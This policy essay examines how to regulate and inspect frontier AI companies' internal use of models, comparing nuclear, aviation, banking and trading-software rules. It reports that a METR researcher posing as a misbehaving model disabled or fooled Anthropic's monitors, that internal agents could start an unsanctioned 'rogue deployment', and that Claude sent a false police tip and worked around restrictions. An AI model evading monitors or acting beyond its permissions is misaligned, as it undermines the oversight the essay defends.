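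A shared pool gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, a reason AI developers now lack. But five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion. Insurers would also have little history on which to base premiums, and a single stolen model could cause thousands of claims at once. The government might have to cover part of the risk, as it did in 1957, and a cap on liability would then amount to a subsidy.

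Price-Anderson also makes an exception for universities. The government covers most of the liability for their research reactors, so they do not need the same private insurance. There is no good reason to extend this exception to a frontier developer's research, which serves a commercial business.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order would cover internal models as well as those on sale.

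The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or comfort, and cites past incidents and executives' own warnings.

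Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses that had not harmed any of their clients. California's voters then required private plaintiffs to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The risk that AI might one day kill everyone does not meet that test.

The nonprofits may still have standing to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened the association's work. The court required that such spending serve the group's existing mission, and it excluded the cost of the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the others could point to staff time spent on harms from AI. They would have to link that time to what each company did, which may be hard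 for a group that ordinarily campaigns about AI.

A business that lost money when an AI agent broke into its systems could show injury more easily, and it could ask for a court order that also protects others. But it might prefer to settle, and a settlement that covered only its own losses would not protect anyone else.

Even if the nonprofits pass this test, a judge may not grant everything they ask for. The Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to stop a practice, but California courts sometimes decline to use it when they would have to decide complex economic policy. A judge may be more willing to forbid tests on live websites without permission than to halt an industry's research. No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit that accuses several of the same developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, so the companies face conflicting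 demands from plaintiffs.

Public officials are in a stronger position than nonprofits. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money, and answers to voters. Officials elsewhere have already sued under other laws. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sought an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, although the judge had not yet ruled.

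## How can outsiders see and check what happens inside?

Courts and officials can restrain a company's conduct only if they know about it. Nearly everything the public knows about internal models comes from their developers or from leaks.

### Why products are easier to watch

Once a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. Regulators can follow this without the company's help. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces no such signals, so regulators cannot see for themselves which models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Even when the results of an internal task reach outsiders, they may not know where those results came from, as happened with the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

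A regulator normally works out whether a law covers a company, then demands information, checks compliance and penalises violations. Kwon and Casper describe how this process becomes circular when a company uses a model internally. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as the model's training compute, abilities and uses, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, officials would need to know whom to ask before they could request a model's code or weights. A company could break that law for years unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

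The circle matters less for the best-known developers, since public information is enough to suspect that OpenAI trains frontier models. It matters more for a company with rich investors and no products, and for models that a known developer keeps secret. A law could break the circle by using signs visible from outside, such as revenue or large chip purchases, to identify companies and then requiring each one to list its internal models, so that officials know what to ask about.

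### Inspectors at reactors and weapons plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Federal rules require the operator to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC has long limited how many years an inspector may spend at one site, and it bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies they inspect.

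Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but it learned from a tip in March 1987 that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant to shut down, and the reactors stayed off for at least two years.

Outsiders can inspect secret work, although secrecy makes it harder. The US Department of Energy and its predecessors oversaw their own nuclear weapons plants for decades, and several became badly contaminated. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff hold security clearances, read secret documents and work at the major sites. The board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject each one. It publishes whatever is not classified, but it cannot fine anyone or close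 a plant.

In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and staff. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right of access. If the board had relied on a voluntary agreement with the department, it would have had no such remedy.

### What the state laws reveal

State AI laws rely mainly on what companies report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives the government power to verify their claims. So far, the law depends much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say.

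| Duty | What it reveals | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential risk summaries (California, New York) | The company's own conclusions about internal use | Nobody outside the company |
| Incident reports (California, New York) | A serious failure, and whether it involved internal use | Victims, if they noticed |
| Registration (New York) | Which large developers operate in the state | Officials, partly from public information |
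| Annual audits (Illinois, from 2028) | An outsider's findings about the developer | The auditor |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | What an employee has seen | The attorney general, by investigating |

California's quarterly summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper observe that both states ask for summaries rather than test data, methods or incident logs, and that neither gives officials a way to check the summaries. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone must first discover that a statement is false.

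Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report later. The false murder tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days, was too minor to count as a critical incident, but a serious incident could go unnoticed for just as long.

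New York's registration requirement gives outsiders some of the information they need. Large developers must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The register will list the developers but not their internal models.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much auditors learn will depend on what they are allowed to see. An auditor who reads only the company's documents can confirm that a monitoring policy exists, but not that the monitoring works.

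California's whistleblower rules protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and send monthly updates on its investigation. An engineer who maintains training software and notices a model tampering with it might not fit this definition, although California's general employment law protects people who report illegal conduct. New York's AI law has no equivalent whistleblower rules.

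Kwon and Casper warn that whistleblowers must recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their careers. But they also think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports this second point, because a tip revealed what the inspectors stationed there had missed. A law should therefore protect anyone who works with internal models, not only the safety team.

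European regulators get little detail about a purely internal model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, they receive the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. The company must submit a detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market.

### METR's trial inspection

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each let METR use the strongest models it had in-house and see their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR assessed each company's internal use as a whole, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of waiting for a release.

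METR concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust to shutdown attempts.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

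Each company could withdraw without METR telling anyone until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It pushed back on few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing these compromises makes it easier for readers to allow for them. But because it relies on companies to invite it back, it is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of access.

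An inspector can also find weaknesses that a company's summary would miss. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors, the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models would therefore find it much harder to evade them, because Anthropic can read those models' reasoning. Anthropic could truthfully have told a regulator that it monitored its agents without mentioning these weaknesses, or even knowing about them.

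METR and Redwood Research later found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during a similar three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Inspectors therefore need the right to return after a first inspection to check that the problems they found have been fixed.

The findings of a periodic inspection also become outdated quickly. METR stopped collecting evidence for the pilot on 16 March and published on 19 May, 64 days later. At the doubled pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, those 64 days would bring as much progress as 128 days at the old rate.

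### More access, more redactions

Anthropic changed its terms for outside reviewers during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR had far more material to examine for its November assessment of acceleration.

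| | Pilot at four companies | Review of misalignment risk | Assessment of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| What METR examined | Internal models and non-public information | Anthropic's internal risk report | Interviews and extensive internal data |
| Could the company stop publication? | No, but it could withdraw beforehand | Yes | No |
| What could it redact? | Its non-public information | Any part | Its non-public information |
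| What did it redact? | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

The review with the deepest access had the most redactions, and the one with the strictest terms had none. Evaluators who see less confidential information have less to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

In November METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know roughly what is missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

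Anthropic had a defensible reason for the redactions, which was to avoid helping rivals, but the company under inspection also decided what was too sensitive to publish. A regulator with secure offices could read the full version and settle disputes over redactions, just as the government, not its contractors, uses classification rules to decide what the public may learn about weapons plants. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which it already has the power to do.

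The company could also narrow the inspection. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders have therefore not confirmed the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D.

### Which facts should companies disclose?

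Inspectors and regulators would find it easier to compare companies if they all answered the same questions. Charnock and colleagues propose a list in four categories, and examine the costs of answering:

| Category | Examples | Cost to the company | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, share of computing power used to run internal models | Reveals strategy and may prompt rivals to speed up | Delay publication, publish rounded figures, give details to regulators |
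| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human direction, how much of their work people review | Reveals valuable methods and may attract criticism | Publish broad descriptions, give details to trusted evaluators |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misalignment | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, get past safeguards | Publish redacted reports, send details through secure channels |
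| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, responses to incidents | Exposes weak procedures and lets laxer rivals serve as an excuse | Publish summaries, keep detailed reviews confidential |

One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A company that cannot answer every question should start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

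The proportion of changes that experts review is especially useful because an evaluator could check it against the company's software records and outsiders could follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 10% within a year, outsiders would know, without seeing any code, that people were losing track of how the company trains its models.

The safeguards protect a company's secrets better than they protect it from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may still dislike what it reads in a confidential report. Reporting exists largely to bring such findings to the regulator's attention. They also raise the more serious problem that a company which must disclose bad findings has a reason not to look for them. The US biology policy counters this by penalising researchers who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result. An AI law could do so by specifying the tests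 that a company must run.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may struggle to verify the reports, but they are too optimistic in thinking that, because a written record could later count against a company, it has only weak incentives to mislead. The record deters a company only if someone can compare it with the facts, and a report can mislead without containing a false statement. Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration in this way, and METR could point this out because it had also read the private version.

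### Can evaluators live inside a company and stay independent?

Companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, whose role is closer to that of the NRC's stationed inspectors. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use, question staff and check whether the company keeps its promises. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators had started by mid-October and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

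OpenAI began more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. A six-week visit on an agreed topic is more like an audit than a permanent inspection, although the assessors may still find serious faults.

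Money is a threat to evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

On the day the companies announced their partnership, more than 100 researchers and other signatories published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which includes a rule that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture fits this rule poorly because in December 2025 it had formed a joint business group with Anthropic, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

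METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it used the company's models for free. It still had reasons to be careful about criticising Anthropic. It said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic. That person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. OpenAI's protocols address conflicts like this with disclosures and cooling-off periods.

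The NRC also gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, but it sets the fees and chooses the inspectors, so a plant cannot replace a strict inspector or stop paying after a bad report. A similar levy on AI developers would solve much of the funding problem without taxpayer money.

Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of them move between companies, evaluators and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A total ban on inspectors with past ties to AI companies could exclude many of the best ones, so disclosure and rotation are more practical. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in training more people and building the tools they need.

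Experts also disagree about what outsiders can check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature, because companies rarely make precise claims and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

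Outsiders can check only some of a company's claims about its internal AI use. An evaluator can check whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents, or whether the company kept a model out of AI R&D during a waiting period. Nobody can yet confirm that a model would never deceive its monitors. Evaluators could begin with the claims they can check and publish the evidence on harder questions so that other researchers can debate it.

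Evaluators also have too many records to read themselves. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. Six evaluators, each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 670 years to read them all. Evaluators will have to use AI to search the records, preferably a model from a different developer, since a company's own model might share the faults the evaluators are looking for.

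### How much should evaluators keep secret?

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing that early would not help attackers. In either case the delay needs a fixed limit, or the company could postpone publication indefinitely by saying the repair was unfinished.

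According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work with OpenAI, even where it cannot publish its findings. For example, it could tell readers that it was unable to examine a model during training. This protection places little burden on OpenAI, and without it readers could mistake an evaluator's silence for a sign that it found no problems.

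### Who can stop a dangerous use?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn the company and, if their agreement allows it, the public, but the company still decides whether to keep using the model. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on such decisions. A public warning can also come too late, because a model could sabotage its successor's training before the evaluator finishes writing a report.

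An internal review board of the kind Stix and colleagues proposed can act faster. OpenAI already has a similar body for releases. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a model's release. But halting a release would not necessarily stop staff from using the model in-house. A board for internal use would need explicit authority over that use, including the power to remove a model's access to training code overnight.

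Medical research shows how such boards can fail. In an investigation published in 2009, the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and asked three commercial review boards to approve a trial of it. Two refused, but the third approved it unanimously. Companies choose and pay these boards, so a company with a bad proposal may be able to find a willing one. AI developers that appointed their own boards could also choose lenient ones. A regulator could make this harder by approving the members, requiring some from outside the company, and occasionally testing the board with a fictional model that it should reject.

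A board also depends on what staff tell it, and embedded evaluators know a great deal but cannot stop anything, so the two would be more useful together. Evaluators could send urgent findings to the board and the regulator at the same time. The board could suspend the model within hours, and the regulator could order a suspension if the board refused. Confidential reporting would protect the company's secrets, and the regulator would not need its own staff in every meeting.

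This arrangement needs a law, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary one when an evaluator makes an awkward request. Amodei includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Such a law would have to let evaluators finish a check that the company wants to stop in order to match the nuclear rules.

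## Do the rules for aircraft, banks and trading software fit better?

Part of the mismatch between frontier AI and the older regimes comes from comparing AI with physical things such as pathogens, pesticides and reactors. Banks and trading firms build software for their own use, change it often and depend on it every day, and US regulators have supervised that use for years. Amodei prefers a comparison with aircraft, whose makers must satisfy a regulator before selling a new design.

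### Frontier models as aircraft

In June 2026 Anthropic's Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He argued that aircraft, cars and drugs are the best analogy for now because they are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

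Amodei does not expect the analogy to last. He wrote that the most powerful models might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules. So he and the people who already cite nuclear rules disagree partly about when the nuclear comparison starts to fit.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one of them, but the FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. AI developers replace their best models within months, so their testers would have to work much faster than the FAA.

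The legislative framework Anthropic published with the essay is weaker on internal use than on release. A developer would publish a system card, which describes one model in detail, only when it gave the public access to that model. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it offers to outsiders but only the internal models that are "substantially riskier". If a company started using such a model internally the day after a report, the public might not learn of it for six months. An independent evaluator with access to the company's best models might find out sooner.

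The framework's possible penalties include fines for deploying a model without adequate safeguards and a ban on deploying other models. The passage on risk reports uses "deploys" to include internal use, but the passages on penalties do not specify whether it does. If a court took the word to mean only release, the company could still use a banned model for AI R&D. Amodei's November proposal removed this doubt by extending the government's power to training and internal use. The June framework would still improve on California's law by covering developers with no revenue if they spent over $1 billion a year on AI R&D.

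Aviation law already regulates manufacturers that fly their own aircraft before selling them. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype. Its pilots must make test flights over open water or sparsely populated areas and may not carry paying passengers. The aircraft has to stay in its assigned area until the flights show that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. An AI law could require a permit before internal use and relax the limits on a model's access as evidence of its safety accumulated.

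The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail when a design changes. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. After an early safety analysis, Boeing made some flight-control software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months. A regulator could similarly order an AI model withdrawn, but the order would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy.

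### How banks check their own models

A bank might use a statistical model to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay. Customers never use the model, but its mistakes can lead the bank to make bad loans. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on such models in April 2011. They and a third agency replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

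The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main elements of the 2011 approach:

1. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, including those still under development.
2. Before first use, reviewers normally validate the model by examining its design, data and assumptions. They need enough expertise and independence to criticise it, and enough influence to get it changed.
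3. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it considers limits on its use or closer monitoring.
4. The bank keeps comparing the model's output with events, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if its performance deteriorates.
5. Anyone who wants to use the model for a new purpose considers what extra risks this brings.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default, and 300 do. If borrowers default independently, the typical random variation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. A gap of 100 is about seven times that, so either the model is wrong or something, such as a recession, has affected many borrowers at once. A bank can run this check every year without waiting for a disaster. An AI agent that writes code and plans experiments produces no single number to compare with events, although its developer can compare its test scores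 with a forecast.

The inventory and the check on new purposes would suit internal AI use well. A developer could not keep a model off the inventory by calling it an experiment, and a model that had been helping engineers with everyday code would need a new check before it could launch training runs. Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models share data or assumptions and could fail together, a problem that is extreme with thousands of copies of one AI model.

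However, the 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, banks decide for themselves how to govern these systems. The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

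The new text also puts less emphasis on who does the checking, because the agencies consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation. That is sensible for a small bank with few specialists, but riskier for a frontier developer, whose reviewers may face strong pressure to approve a model that would help the company catch up with a rival.

When JPMorgan Chase's investment office wanted a new model for measuring trading risk in January 2012, the bank's independent reviewers approved it under pressure to finish quickly. The model cut the office's measured risk roughly in half. One formula in the spreadsheets used for part of the calculation divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The office lost more than $6 billion on its trades that year. An AI law that required validation would have to protect the reviewers' time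 as well as their independence.

### Limits on orders before they reach an exchange

Trading software can do damage within seconds, so US brokers must have controls that act before a trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

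The US rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Only authorised people may use the trading systems. The broker must keep control of the financial limits itself, review all its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

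The rule, which is still in force, covers a broker's trades with its own money as well as those it makes for customers. It applies to any order a program sends to an exchange, even if the broker calls the program experimental. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* reports that the brokerage industry's own regulator expects firms to match the limits to their business and record any changes they make during the day.

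### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a piece of this program that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter had stopped the old code once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which would now keep sending orders after it had traded enough shares.

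In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated the old code. Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

The scheme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders to the market for customer requests it had already filled.

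Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running the old code too. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

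Knight's trading also gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Senior staff could see the shares piling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $100 million in about 40 seconds, so an automatic limit of that size would have stopped the trading long before anyone understood the fault.

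Knight had done much of the paperwork. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it did not state that Knight complied. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

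Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost on the trades, so the risk of a similar loss gave brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

### Automatic limits for AI agents

A limit like the one Knight lacked could work for AI because it does not depend on knowing what might go wrong. A developer could cap the computing power its agents may use for training runs without a person's approval, or the number of forms they may submit to outside websites. The caps on outgoing data that protect model weights work the same way. A regulator could test such a cap by asking the company to try to exceed it.

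People would need to control these limits, just as brokers may not let customers control the brokers' financial limits. A developer might ask an agent to maintain the software that restricts that agent, so a person should have to approve any change to the software.

Giving staff access to a new model in stages reduces risk only if the company tests the model under realistic conditions at each stage and reviews the results before moving on. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but it did not check each server, and the faulty one caused no trouble until real orders arrived.

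Limits on quantity do little against a single harmful action. Claude sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in a single form, which a cap of ten forms an hour would have allowed. A few poisoned examples in a training dataset could also be too few to trigger a limit. Unlike trading software, which does not look for ways around its limits, Claude worked around restrictions in several of the incidents Anthropic reported in October.

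### Where the three comparisons fit

The table compares aircraft, bank models and trading software with frontier AI on the five differences that separate it from the older regimes:

| Frontier AI | Aircraft | Bank models | Trading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model speeds up the building of its successor | Test flights supply data, but people design the next aircraft | Results help staff improve the next model | Profits can pay for better software |
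| A thief can copy the weights and use them | A thief can copy the plans but must still build the aircraft | A copy is easy to run but seldom dangerous | A copy needs money and access to a market |
| Hazards appear unplanned | Some do, but the physics is well understood | Models fail when conditions change, usually by giving wrong estimates | Faults can be surprising, but they do harm through orders |
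| No physical material marks where duties begin | Duties begin before the first flight | Checks normally come before first use | Limits apply to every order |
| The people at risk are scattered | Mostly passengers, crew and people below | Customers and shareholders, or the public in a banking crisis | Investors anywhere in the market |

The rules for banks and brokers show that regulators can supervise software even though it has no physical quantity to measure. Regulators can base duties on how software is used or what it is connected to, and can require continuing checks on systems that change. These rules also have no exemption for software that helps to develop a product, so the difficulty of deciding where AI research ends and use begins comes partly from copying the chemical rules.

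The financial rules depend on people being able to measure losses in money and cap them. Knight's own capital absorbed most of its loss, and the exchange cancelled trades in six of the stocks whose prices moved most. A bank must hold capital equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets to absorb losses from bad loans. An AI company could set money aside to compensate victims, but that money would not bring back people killed by a biological weapon or retrieve a stolen model.

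These regimes also have supervisors with long experience and secure legal powers. The OCC dates from 1863, the SEC from 1934 and the FAA from 1958. A firm needs official permission to run a national bank or sell airliners, so the supervisor knows it exists and can demand its records. The financial rules are workable largely because of this authority, which a new AI law would have to create. Bank supervisors can act before a product enters the market, but Kwon and Casper argue that current AI laws inherited the assumption that duties begin at that point.

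None of these three sets of rules addresses a model that helps its developer build the next one faster. A bank can spend several months validating a model while the rest of its business changes little, but an AI company that uses a model during validation may have used it to train the next one before validation finishes. The same permission, in urgent cases, to use a model before it is validated would be dangerous in a race, because every developer could claim an urgent need.

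### A search of other federal rules

Most writers choose their comparisons by intuition. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried a more systematic approach for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research organisation. They scored federal agencies on the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, fines on large companies, and how often their rules mention assessing risk or uncertainty. These agencies were among the highest scorers:

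| Agency | Overall percentile | Its highest-scoring regulation |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 100 | Hazardous air pollutants |
| Federal Reserve | 100 | Bank capital |
| SEC | 99 | General rules on securities trading |
| OCC | 99 | Bank capital |
| FAA's commercial space office | 98 | Launch safety |
| NRC | 98 | Reactor licensing |
| FAA | 96 | Design of large aircraft |

The percentiles don't show the large gap at the top, where EPA scored almost twice as high as the Federal Reserve on another scale. But EPA's leading regulations concern air pollution, not research on new chemicals. The Federal Reserve's position also depends heavily on rules on capital, one of which contains nearly half of the agency's mentions of risk assessment. Those rules address risk thoroughly, but they manage it by requiring banks to hold enough money to cover losses, which is the part that transfers least well to AI.

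The search would have missed the bank guidance on models, because guidance is not part of the Code of Federal Regulations, but it did pick up the SEC regulation that contains the market access rule. The list of selected agencies leaves out the Department of Health and Human Services, on the grounds that its high score came mostly from work other than regulation. That department helps run the select agent programme, one of the closest precedents for guarding model weights.

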